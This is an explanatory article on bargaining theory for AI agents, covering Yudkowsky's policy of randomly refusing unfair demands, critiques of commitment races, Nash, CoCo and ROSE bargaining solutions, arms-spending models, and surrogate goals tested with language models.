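Someone who follows the policy considers only what the other side demands. A proposer who locked in an offer of $4 last year has the same 83 percent chance of acceptance as one who thought of it a moment ago, so committing first gains nothing. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the race to commit happens only between agents that behave foolishly when an opponent seems committed.

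His argument relies on *logical decision theory*, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of it. Under the more standard causal theory, a responder offered $1 should take it, because refusing only loses the dollar. A proposer who knows this will offer $1. Under logical decision theory, the responder also considers what the proposer would have offered if it had predicted a refusal. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* accordingly treats a reputation for refusing $4 offers 17 percent of the time as a reputation for being rational, whereas economists might call the same behaviour a useful kind of irrationality.

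The policy also loses few deals when two sides nearly agree on what is fair. If one side thinks its fair share is $5.01 and the other thinks that share is $5, flatly refusing anything unfair would leave both with nothing. Under the policy, about one deal in 500 fails. An agent known to follow it should seldom face threats, since making one would leave the threatener slightly worse off than a fair deal would.

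An opponent might try to get round the policy by making itself incapable of bargaining. Yudkowsky imagines a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9. He would offer it $9 at most 55 percent of the time, because otherwise people would have a reason to build such robots. But he would still accept an unfairly small harvest from a field, since nobody designed the field to exploit him. This distinction gives opponents a reason to resemble a natural obstacle. They can also send someone with no authority to negotiate, as companies do when they leave customer service staff to deal with an angry customer.

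The policy is still an unproven proposal. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived a solution of this kind from formal decision theory, and he offered his own informally. Kokotajlo, who described the commitment races problem, agrees that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such demands gracefully. He is less sure that the AI systems people build will, since they might pick up cruder ways of reasoning from their designers or their training. Even so, he thinks AI systems as competent at this as people are would most likely squabble a bit and then settle on a stable set of rules.

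### What honest disagreement costs

Under this policy, the responder punishes sincere mistakes as heavily as greed because it can't tell them apart. Suppose one side honestly believes it deserves more than half of 100 units and demands that much, while the other thinks 50 each is fair. The table leaves out the small extra margin that makes unfair demands slightly unprofitable.

| Proposer's claim | Deals that fail | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
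|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17% | 50 | 33 |
| 70 | 29% | 50 | 21 |
| 80 | 38% | 50 | 13 |
| 90 | 44% | 50 | 6 |

With a demand of 60, about one deal in six fails, and with a demand of 80, three in eight fail. The proposer averages 50 in every row, so the whole loss relative to an even split falls on the responder, who only wanted that split.

The losses fall differently if the other side makes the offer. A responder who thinks 60 is their own fair share sees an even split as a demand for 50 by someone entitled to 40, and accepts it just under four fifths of the time. Both sides then average about 40. If the responder thinks they deserve 80, they accept an even split only about two fifths of the time, and both sides average about 20. An inflated idea of one's own share therefore lowers one's own average, at least when the other side moves first.

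Some loss may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky devised the policy in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining rule can avoid all waste and also give nobody a reason to lie about what they want. Armstrong suggested a gentler rule, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. With claims of 60 and 50, the first side would get 50 and the second 40, with 10 wasted. The first does no worse than in the table and the second does better. But because the first side's payoff no longer depends on its own claim, it could raise that claim to 80 and cut the second side to 20 without losing anything, which would suit a spiteful opponent or a blackmailer. Yudkowsky's rule discourages this by slightly reducing a side's expected payoff each time it raises its claim.

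Disagreements should also shrink with experience. The children in the novel play until they converge on a shared idea of what is fair. This is riskier outside a classroom, because a negotiator who revises her idea of fairness whenever a deal fails gives others a reason to hold out. Samin would let children learn from one another in this way but thinks an agent dealing with complete strangers should probably not adjust, and certainly not towards an unequal split. If neither side adjusts, the losses continue for as long as they deal with each other. A failure rate of one in six might be tolerable when failure means a lost sale, but not when it means a war.

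### Opponents who expected something else

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) contains the most serious objection to the policy. An agent deters unfair demands only if the other side, before settling on a demand, knows or correctly guesses how the agent will respond. In a race to commit, the other side may settle on a demand first.

Suppose Bob has to fix his demand before he learns anything about Alice. He thinks there is a 25 percent chance that she accepts any offer and a 75 percent chance that she follows the policy. A demand for 60 out of 100 is worth 60 to him in the first case and just under 50 in the second, for an average of about 52. An even split is worth only 50, so he commits to 60. Alice does follow the policy, so there is about a one in six chance that both get nothing. Demanding 60 from her gives Bob no advantage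 on average, but it was a sensible gamble given what he believed.

Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 out of $10 with 70 percent probability, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90 percent of the time instead, offering $3 becomes more profitable than an even split. The others can restore the deterrent by refusing more often. In Bob's case, people like Alice would have to accept a demand for 60 less than 78 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. If half of all responders accepted anything, the figure would be 67 percent. The more responders give in, the more deals the others have to refuse, and this deters Bob only if he knows that they will.

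DiGiovanni argues that the policy would solve the problem completely only under one of two assumptions. The first is that nearly every agent powerful enough to matter will adopt it. He doubts this, because agents that accept the same decision theory may model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on whom one expects to meet, and different agents will have met different opponents. The second is that the other side will adjust its demand to Alice's policy. But Alice refuses to adjust her policy to the other side's demand, because she doesn't want to be exploited, and the other side may refuse to adjust for the same reason.

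The two positions are more alike than they seem. Refusing $4 costs the responder $4, so a declared policy of sometimes refusing is a threat in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky insists that the responder is removing the incentive to distort what is fair, not retaliating. An opponent who sincerely thinks 60 is fair could give the same justification for refusing to take less.

The argument resumed in 2026, after the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between AI systems, wrote in an agenda that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on how to split things. A reader answered that smart agents using logical decision theory would solve this problem by following Samin's policy. DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that Bob would be wrong to threaten someone he knows will follow the policy, and that the danger is that Bob threatens someone he mistakenly expects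 to follow a different one.

Defenders reply that even if Bob has already committed, Alice still accepts his demand most of the time, so the loss is much smaller than if she always refused. They add that Bob may be able to read her code or predict her behaviour, and if he can't, he may have learned from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni grants that these are real possibilities, but an agent that commits to a high demand can equally hope that others will predict its behaviour and give way. And if some agents have already committed to high demands, insisting on fairness with everyone is risky.

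Unfair demands are still at a disadvantage, because fewer kinds of agents will accept them than fair ones, and agents who face threats can help one another resist. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But he thinks others are too confident in ruling it out, since an AI with unusual values might care little about the harm a fight would cause.

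Another reply is that researchers can leave these problems to future AI systems, which will be better at solving them. DiGiovanni answers that an AI could gain enough power to enter dangerous negotiations before it could reason well about them. He adds that people might build a bad policy into early systems, for example by training them to refuse unfair demands with a set probability and adding no other safeguards.

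He seems right that the policy cannot guarantee an end to the race. It is more convincing as a response to an unfair demand than as a reason to think that nobody will make one.

DiGiovanni finds a different weakness in the 2013 version, in which each side offers a series of deals that get worse for both until their offers meet. A hostile AI might refuse to take part if it expected its opponent to back down anyway. It might also fear that its opponent would open with a larger demand, knowing that the procedure would prevent a costly fight. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but would then have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

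### When the other side's payoffs are unknown

The responder can't work out the right probability without knowing what success and failure are worth to the other side. In Samin's game of Chicken, suppose the committed driver would lose only 10 in a crash, not 100. The limit on how often the other driver can swerve falls from 97 percent to 12/15, or 80 percent. If the other driver wrongly assumes a loss of 100 and swerves 97 percent of the time, the committed driver averages about 4.6, well above the fair 2, and so gains by committing.

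In ordinary Chicken it helps to seem fearless, but a threatener facing a driver who follows this policy benefits from seeming terrified of a crash, because that driver will then swerve more often. A cautious driver who can't tell how much the threatener would really lose in a crash would swerve at most 80 percent of the time. If the cautious driver would lose 100 in a crash, their average payoff drops from about −4 to about −21.

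Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all. Someone with partial information should give in rarely enough to be certain they aren't rewarding the threat. Following this advice requires knowing that the demand is a threat. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is recovering its money, and ignoring it would be foolish. Bandits who demand half a village's wheat may be bluffing, or may prefer to kill the farmers and take everything. They have an incentive to pretend that they would profit from the killing, because the advice about threats would then not apply, so the farmers have to judge whether the bandits are lying.

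How much a demander loses from a refusal also depends on its alternatives. Suppose a proposer wants 60 out of 100 and can try a second responder if the first refuses. If each responder accepts 5/6 of the time, the proposer gets a deal 35 times out of 36 and averages about 58. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky warns that one must allow for the other side's chance of getting the same offer elsewhere.

The proposer must also believe that the responder will follow the dice. If the roll means refusing $4, the responder would still be better off taking the money, so the proposer may suspect that the refusals will never happen. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a real attempt by an employee who ran a risk analysis team at a financial company. The employee told the boss in advance that the chance of staying in the job was 100 percent after the top performance rating, 90 percent after an average one,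 70 percent after a below-average one and 50 percent after being put on an improvement plan. The employee got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed because of the result. The boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to set the random number in a way the company could check, but the company thought this unnecessary. One reader warned that the scheme would destroy trust in most workplaces. Another raised a small version of DiGiovanni's problem, pointing out that a proposer who had already locked in an offer would keep it and let the responder roll.

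### How people refuse low offers

People in ultimatum games also refuse lower offers more often. The table compares acceptance rates that Yudkowsky takes from an earlier study with the highest rates his policy allows.

| Offer out of $10 | People who accept | Policy's limit | Proposer's average from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 100% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 |
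| $2 | 27% | 63% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | 56% | $1.80 |

At $4 the two rates are close, but people punish lower offers much more heavily. Yudkowsky suggests this may be sensible in a world with pushovers. These rates are for a whole group, though, and each person may have a fixed minimum they will accept. A proposer who doesn't know whom they are facing has the same incentives either way.

Other groups accept slightly unfair offers so often that these offers earn proposers more than an even split. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* reports experiments with farmers in Kenya and students in the United States. The farmers accepted offers of 40 percent of the money 96 percent of the time, so proposers who made them kept an average of 58 percent of the total, compared with 50 percent from an even split. Those who offered 30 percent averaged only 36 percent. The students accepted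 offers of 30 percent 85 percent of the time, so proposers who made them averaged about 60 percent. In both groups, the most common offer was the one that earned proposers the most. This supports the idea that people fit their demands to the refusals they expect, although these proposers probably knew the habits of the people they dealt with, who were from their own community.

People are also much more likely to accept $2 when the rules prevent the proposer from offering more. This fits the policy, since refusing then couldn't encourage a better offer. But people who refuse unfair offers may not be fair-minded. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* found no correlation between refusing such offers and behaving generously or cooperatively in other games.

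Responders accept lower offers when they compete with each other. In an experiment that CORE Econ describes, the average accepted offer was 43 percent of the money when a proposer faced one responder, but 26 percent when two responders received the same offer and either could accept it. A responder who refused in the second case could not be sure that the proposer would lose money, because the other responder might accept.

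## Bargaining solutions that give no credit for the power to harm

A responder who refuses unfair demands at random needs some idea of what a fair deal is. Game theorists have proposed several definitions, and the standard ones give a larger share to a side that can do more damage. Agents who bargain by such a rule have an incentive to build weapons even if they never mean to use them. In 2022, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer Diffractor proposed a rule that removes most of this incentive.

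### What Nash left out and then put in

The best-known definition comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, looked for a rule that would waste nothing and would treat two people in identical positions identically. The rule also had to give the same answer whatever units measured each person's satisfaction, and removing options that the two would not have chosen anyway had to leave the bargain unchanged. Only one rule meets all these conditions, the Nash bargaining solution from Kokotajlo's example, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If a deal gives them *u*₁ and *u*₂ and failing to agree gives them *d*₁ and *d*₂, that product is

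(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

In Nash's example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and he barters with Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball too, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be 56.

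The rule is simpler with money. If those units were dollars, the most valuable trade would be the book for the pen, the toy and the knife. It would leave Bill $18 better off and Jack no better off, so Bill would also pay Jack $9, and each would gain $9.

Nash assumed in 1950 that neither person could affect the other without the other's consent, which rules out threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) dropped this assumption. In it, each side first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal. The two threats together set the disagreement point, and the 1950 rule then determines the bargain. Both sides know this when they choose their threats.

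Let *M* be the most that the two sides can earn together. If they can pay each other, they split whatever they gain over the disagreement point equally, so the first side gets

*d*₁ + (*M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *M*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

Only the difference between the two fallback payoffs affects the split. A side gains 50 cents for each dollar it takes off the other side's fallback and loses 50 cents for each dollar it takes off its own. Making a threat therefore increases a side's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself.

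This works only if the sides would carry out their threats, as Nash assumed they would. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two players interact indefinitely.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same result by splitting a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same outcome. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, is the highest payoff possible in the cooperative part plus the player's payoff in the competitive part when both play optimally.

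They illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors, who can each go to an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If both choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First vendor at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First vendor at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

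Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second earns $100. They would earn the most together, $680, if the second vendor went to the airport, and an equal split would give each $340. In the competitive part, both again choose the beach, where the first vendor is $200 ahead. Half of that lead, $100, is added to the first vendor's share and subtracted from the second's, so the first gets $440 and the second gets $240. To reach this split, the second vendor goes to the airport and the first pays them $160.

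In *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010), the players never carry out the competition for advantage and work out its result only to set the size of the payment. In this example, this does no harm because the fallback is ordinary business. But suppose the second vendor learns how to spread a rumour that would drive every customer away from both carts. Spreading it would cost the second vendor $100 and the first $300, compared with competing at the beach. With the rumour available, neither vendor is ahead in the competitive part, and the CoCo value becomes $340 each. The second vendor therefore gains $100 without spreading the rumour.

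Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives a general version. If one side can take an action that it doesn't care about but the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, it gets paid $500 not to take it. Suppose each side can spend $200 to build a weapon that makes such an action possible. Building it adds $300 to a side's payoff whatever the other side does, but if both build one, the advantages cancel and each has wasted $200. The bargaining rule has therefore created a Prisoner's Dilemma.

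Other standard rules have the same fault. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) reports that all the major solutions that let players choose their threats, including those of Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, give the same result when two players can pay each other. The CoCo value is also the only solution that satisfies five fairly natural conditions, so any alternative must violate at least one of them.

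Diffractor would drop the condition that gaining an option never lowers a player's payoff. In a game of Chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone installs a wheel, the opponent can start asking this driver to swerve some of the time. The argument for the CoCo value treats a person who could stop harming others as if they couldn't, like the driver without a wheel.

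One reader of these posts doubted that there was a problem to solve. The reader argued that people recoil from threats because they already live under agreements not to make them, and discussing threats feels like abandoning those agreements. So, in this reader's view, the CoCo value could still correctly describe what purely selfish bargainers would do. That may be so, but Diffractor is asking which rule agents should adopt, and a rule that rewards agents for acquiring the means to harm others is a poor choice even if it predicts behaviour well.

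### When one side can only pay

Diffractor's alternative is the *ROSE value*, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". The simplest case has two people, Alice and Bob, and Alice can do nothing except pay Bob. Bob has these options:

| Bob's option | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| His favourite | 0 | 41 |
| The most productive | 70 | 30 |
| A threat | −50 | 35 |

If Alice paid nothing, Bob would choose his favourite option and get 41. The productive option is worth 100 to the two of them together, so they should choose it and divide the value with a payment. Under ROSE, Alice pays Bob 11, which brings his total to 41 and leaves her with 59. She might add a cent to give him a reason to switch.

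The CoCo value gives Bob half the joint maximum, which is 50, plus half his lead over Alice in the competitive part of the game. Without the threat, his best move in that part is his favourite option, which puts him 41 ahead, so he gets 50 + 20.5 = 70.5. The threat would put him 85 ahead, raising his total to 50 + 42.5 = 92.5.

| | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | ROSE value (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
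| Without the threat | 29.5, 70.5 | 59, 41 |
| With the threat | 7.5, 92.5 | 59, 41 |

Bob's threat earns him 22 under the CoCo value and nothing under ROSE, which counts only what Bob could get by pleasing himself.

Bob could still gain from a disguised threat if bargaining started from his favourite option and the gain of 59 were split equally. This rule may seem fairer, since it would give him 70.5 whether or not he had the original threat. But suppose he also had an option that gave Alice 50 and him 41. If he liked his original favourite a cent more than this one, he would get about 70.5. If he liked it a cent less, the starting point would be much better for Alice, and he would get 45.5. He could therefore gain 25 by claiming a tiny preference for the option that leaves Alice with nothing. Diffractor wanted a rule under which small changes in what people want have only small effects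 on what they get.

### Why Bob gets exactly 41

In this simple case, Diffractor proves that ROSE is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- The two sides never leave money unclaimed.
- Neither side gets less than it could secure alone.
- Adding or removing an option that duplicates what its owner could already do changes nothing.
- An extra option never makes Bob worse off.
- Giving Bob the power to destroy any amount of either side's payoff, at no cost to himself, changes nothing.

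The proof begins with an easier game in which Bob has only two options. He can press a button that gives Alice 59 and himself 41, or he can take the productive option, which gives Alice 70 and himself 30. Bob can secure 41 by pressing the button, and Alice gets at least 59 whatever he does. Since they can share at most 100, they must get exactly 59 and 41.

If Bob now gains the power to destroy payoffs, the answer stays the same by the last condition. Giving him back his favourite option and his threat doesn't let him do anything new. He could already produce the result of his favourite option by pressing the button and destroying 59 of Alice's payoff, and the result of his threat by pressing it and destroying 109 of hers and 6 of his own. So the answer is still 59 and 41.

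Finally, removing the button and the power to destroy leaves the original game. Losing options can't help Bob, so he gets at most 41. He can still choose his favourite option, so he gets at least 41. Nothing is wasted, so Alice gets the other 59.

The CoCo value fails the last condition because it would reward Bob for the power to destroy. The fourth condition is easier to accept here than in general, because Alice can only pay. She can't take advantage of Bob's extra options the way the opponent did with the steering wheel.

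### When both sides can act

In a full two-player game, the answer depends on who moves first, so ROSE averages over both orders. The side that moves first assumes that the other will respond selfishly, and pays it just enough to choose the response that maximizes their joint total. If the first side makes move *a* and the other responds with *b*, the most that the first side can extract is

*S*₁(*a*) = max over *b* of (*u*₁ + *u*₂) − max over *b* of *u*₂.

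Let *S*₁ be the largest such amount over all the first side's moves, and *S*₂ the same thing with the roles reversed. The side that moves second concedes this amount, proposes the plan that is best for both together, and keeps the rest. Averaged over the two orders, the first side gets

½*S*₁ + ½(*M* − *S*₂) = *M*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2.

This looks like the formula for Nash's threats, but each side gets credit for the value it can extract by paying for cooperation, and the fallback payoffs no longer appear.

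For the vendors, *M* is $680. If the first vendor moves first and goes to the beach, the second would earn $100 by following. The first pays the second $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If the second vendor moves first and goes to the beach, the first would earn $300 by following. The second pays the first $60 to stay at the airport, which leaves the second with $140. The first vendor then proposes the better plan of swapping locations, lets the second keep $140 and takes the remaining $540. Averaged over the two orders, the first vendor gets $560 and the second gets $120.

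The rumour makes no difference. If the second vendor moved first and spread it, neither cart would earn anything, so the vendor would have nothing to extract and would do better going to the beach for $140. If the second vendor moved second and responded selfishly, they would never spread the rumour, because it earns them nothing. However, ROSE gives the second vendor much less than the CoCo value does, even when nobody can threaten anyone.

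With more than two players, ROSE averages over every order in which they could move. Diffractor first tried treating rival coalitions as two large players, but this failed in an example where several people share a house with a bomb that explodes unless someone feeds it a dollar. If the bomb is treated as a player that values exploding a dollar more than not exploding, that earlier rule gives it less than it could get by exploding, so it explodes.

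### Harm that still pays

The ROSE value is unaffected by threats that hurt the other side equally whatever it does, but it can change with threats that depend on how the other side responds. Suppose the second vendor can go to the beach and arrange to give away free hot dogs if the first vendor comes too, so that neither earns anything there. The first vendor's best response is then to go to the airport for $240. The second vendor can now get $200 by moving first, up from $140.

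| | CoCo value (first, second) | ROSE value (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful option | $440, $240 | $560, $120 |
| Rumour that ruins all trade | $340, $340 | $560, $120 |
| Free hot dogs only if joined | $360, $320 | $530, $150 |

The conditional threat earns the second vendor $30 under ROSE and $80 under the CoCo value. A harsher threat would earn no more under ROSE, because nobody can get more than their best available payoff without side payments, which is $200 here. If both sides perfected such threats, the result would be roughly that of tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome.

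A rule that ignored every conditional threat might not be desirable. One reader pointed out that a homeowner who will defend their gold against a burglar is also making a conditional threat. A burglar should take that threat seriously. Separating this kind of deterrence from extortion requires a prior idea of who owns what, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

Diffractor later reported a different rule that provably does not reward conditional threats, but said a lot of work remained. Diffractor also extended the uniqueness proof to all two-player games with side payments, but needed conditions that seemed less obvious than the original five.

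ROSE also rewards harm that benefits the person doing it. If Bob's threat gave him 45 instead of 35, he would get 45. That is reasonable if he has a real alternative to cooperating, but a robber who profits from robbery would also be compensated for stopping. The rule also gives Bob a reason to start enjoying Alice's losses, or to pretend that he does. A reader of *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* raised a similar worry about an earlier proposal, whose fallback was a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change if talks failed. Under that proposal, agents might change their own preferences before bargaining to get a better fallback.

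### The baker's bread

ROSE's treatment of people who help others is harder to defend. Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which one player can give up $1 to bring the other $101. Under the CoCo value, the second player pays the first $51 and each gains $50. Under ROSE, the helper gets the dollar back and the other player keeps the whole $100, because the helper had no better alternative.

Another reader gave the example of a baker who has already made a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under ROSE, Alice should pay one cent. If the ingredients cost $1, the baker has lost 99 cents and won't bake again.

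The baker could phone Alice before baking and agree on a price of $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance she will want the bread, she can promise $1.01 regardless or $2.02 if she takes it. This covers the ingredients, but they have to bargain before every investment, and the baker still makes almost no profit. The CoCo value gives the baker half of what the bread is worth to Alice. Rewarding people for their power to help encourages them to develop it, and ROSE removes much of this incentive along with the reward for harm.

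### When the sides can't pay each other

Governments can rarely settle a territorial dispute with cash. For such cases, Diffractor converts the two sides' payoffs into an imaginary currency. The exchange rate at a given outcome depends on how much one side would lose if the other gained a little. An outcome is a *ROSE point* if the ROSE value, calculated at that outcome's own exchange rate, gives both sides the same payoffs as the outcome itself.

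A ROSE point mostly doesn't depend on how bad a breakdown would be. Walking away matters only because it limits what the other side can ask for. If two negotiators have found a ROSE point and then learn that failing to agree would kill them both, they should keep the same agreement unless this removes a limit that one of them was relying on. That negotiator may then have to concede more. Both sides also do at least as well at a ROSE point as they would expect to do by tossing a coin for the right to choose any outcome the loser would accept. The Nash solution does not guarantee this.

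But one bargaining problem can have several ROSE points, and Diffractor gives an example with three. If Alice insists on one point and Bob on another, they are back to arguing over whose idea of fairness counts. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which point to choose, because each round should leave less at stake, but hasn't proved that this works. A stubborn player could also hold out for everything that remains.

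No one has proved that every game without side payments has a ROSE point. Diffractor's general theorem gives conditions under which points of this kind exist, but ROSE fails one of them. The theorem requires that a player whose own payoffs count for almost nothing still receive something for helping others, and under ROSE such a player may get nothing.

### Division rules and spending on arms

ROSE is new and nobody seems to have tested it, but economists had already asked whether a rule that depends less on threats would reduce the resources spent on arming. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) study two sides that dispute a piece of land. Each side divides its workers between making guns and producing goods. More guns give it a better chance of winning a war, but both sides would rather divide the land than gamble on getting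 all or none of it. They first choose how many guns to make, then divide the land by a rule that both expected from the start.

The paper compares three rules. Under *split the surplus*, both sides gain equally compared with fighting. Under *equal sacrifice*, each side gives up the same amount from its ideal deal, the one the other side would only just accept over war. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls between them. Two identical sides each get half the land under all three rules, but they buy the most guns under split the surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so equal sacrifice leaves both richest.

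An example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose neither side has any other land, output is the square root of land multiplied by labour, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the guns. Solving the model gives these results:

| Rule | Labour spent on guns | Output compared with having no guns |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 45% | 74% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35% | 81% |
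| Equal sacrifice | 27% | 86% |

Under split the surplus, an extra gun raises its owner's war payoff and lowers the opponent's, and both changes directly increase the owner's share. Under equal sacrifice, the gun affects the settlement only by changing each side's ideal deal. Adding the gun also takes a worker out of production, which makes the owner's ideal deal worse and weakens its claim. Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of their proof because it was hard to compare, but in their simulations it behaved much like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

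Even under the equal sacrifice rule, more than a quarter of the workforce makes guns in this example. A rule that ignored guns would reduce that share further, but then a side that secretly armed might do better by fighting than by accepting its half.

There may be no rule that both sides prefer, but only when the sides differ substantially. In the researchers' numerical examples, neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever the best rule for both.

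The paper suggests that this may explain why diplomats condemn threats while their governments keep buying weapons. The condemnations may help maintain a norm that makes weapons less useful in negotiations, even if they look hypocritical. This idea is plausible, but the paper contains no evidence about what real governments spend under different norms.

### Following the rule alone

The arming model assumes that both sides follow the same rule. In the example with Alice and Bob, suppose Alice follows ROSE and offers Bob 41, but Bob has committed to carrying out his threat unless he gets 92.5. She gets 7.5 if she gives in. If she refuses, she gets 59 if he backs down and −50 if he doesn't. Refusing is better only if she thinks he is more than about 53 percent likely to back down.

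Bob can have 41 without a threat. If he commits himself to one, he gets 92.5 if Alice gives in and 35 if she refuses, so he should make the threat if he thinks there is more than about a 10 percent chance that she will give in. (This is also the highest probability with which she could accept his demand if she followed the policy of refusing unfair demands at random.) To deter him, Alice has to convince him that she will almost certainly refuse, although refusing is good for her only if he is likely to back down.

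The expectation that people will give in to threats can therefore sustain itself, and so can the expectation that they will refuse. Threats gain little when people rarely give in, so few people make them. When people usually give in, threats are common, and someone who refuses alone gets hurt. An agent that expects others to keep making threats has little reason to adopt ROSE in a single encounter, but it may have a reason if it expects to meet many opponents who will hear how it treated earlier ones.

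Some agents would also lose from a general change. Bob, for example, would oppose it because his payoff would fall from 92.5 to 41. Two similar sides that are both paying for weapons have more to gain, and so do agents that have to choose a rule before they know which of them will be strong. Even these agents would need a way to check each other's payoffs, since a figure like Bob's 41 depends on what he really wants.

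One of Diffractor's readers thought a bargaining rule should start from what would happen if talks broke down, so that everyone would rather use the rule than walk away. If Bob would carry out his threat, a rule that ignores it leaves Alice relying on a fallback she doesn't have. Another reader argued that an agent that chooses its policy in advance might sensibly resolve to carry out its threats, in which case they aren't empty. Diffractor replied that Bob would resolve to do this only because he expects Alice to give in. This is a good reason for everyone to stop giving in together, but it doesn't protect the first person who stops. Other remedies are meant to make threats less harmful without the two sides first having to agree on what is fair.

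## Surrogate goals and renegotiation

Yudkowsky's policy and Diffractor's rule both change what bargainers demand or accept. Other proposals leave the demands unchanged and reduce the harm done when they clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda mentions two rough precedents. In single combat, two champions fight in place of their armies. In counting coup, a custom among some Native American peoples, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy, without having to kill him.

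Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make his business decisions. Alice, a competitor, tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she wastes her money and Bob loses customers. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses this example to explain a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that Bob gives his agent so that others threaten something he doesn't mind losing. Bob has the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent gives in as often as before. If it refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

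According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the next year. Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, calls the extra goal a "honeypot" for threats. Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

### What Alice has to believe

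Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and bring Alice $200, and the advertisements would cost him $500 in lost business. The agent gives in to 80 percent of threats, and Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses.

| | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens to run advertisements | $140 | $340 |
| Alice threatens to burn the money | $140 | $240 |

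The surrogate goal leaves Alice's gain unchanged, so she has no reason to object to it, but she also has no reason to switch to the new threat. Bob could create one by having the agent give in slightly less often to threats of advertising. At 79 percent, that threat would be worth $137 to her, so she would prefer to threaten burning. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Alice might ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, and the agent would then respond differently to real threats.

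The arrangement also requires Alice to have good evidence that the agent treats the two threats alike. Burning money never hurts Bob, so he would like an agent that only pretends to care about it. If Alice suspects that the agent would give in to a threat to burn money only half the time, that threat is worth just $50 to her, and she goes back to advertisements.

A surrogate goal requires less from Bob than his other options because it avoids two problems. An agent that never gives in would leave Alice worse off, so she would have a reason to resist the change. Paying her to leave Bob alone would require him to estimate what her threats are worth.

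But Bob may not know what each threat would cost Alice to carry out. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information as one of two key obstacles, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows the costs, including damage to its reputation. Suppose the advertisements would also bring Alice some customers, so that their net cost to her would be only $60. Threatening Bob with them is then worth $148 to her, and she won't switch to threatening to burn $100. Bob could have the agent treat burning $60 as equally bad. But if the advertisements would in fact cost Alice the full $100, this change raises the value of threatening him from $140 to $148. It is therefore hard for Bob to be sure of deflecting the threats without risking encouraging them.

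### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat two such threats alike. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. The company's ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

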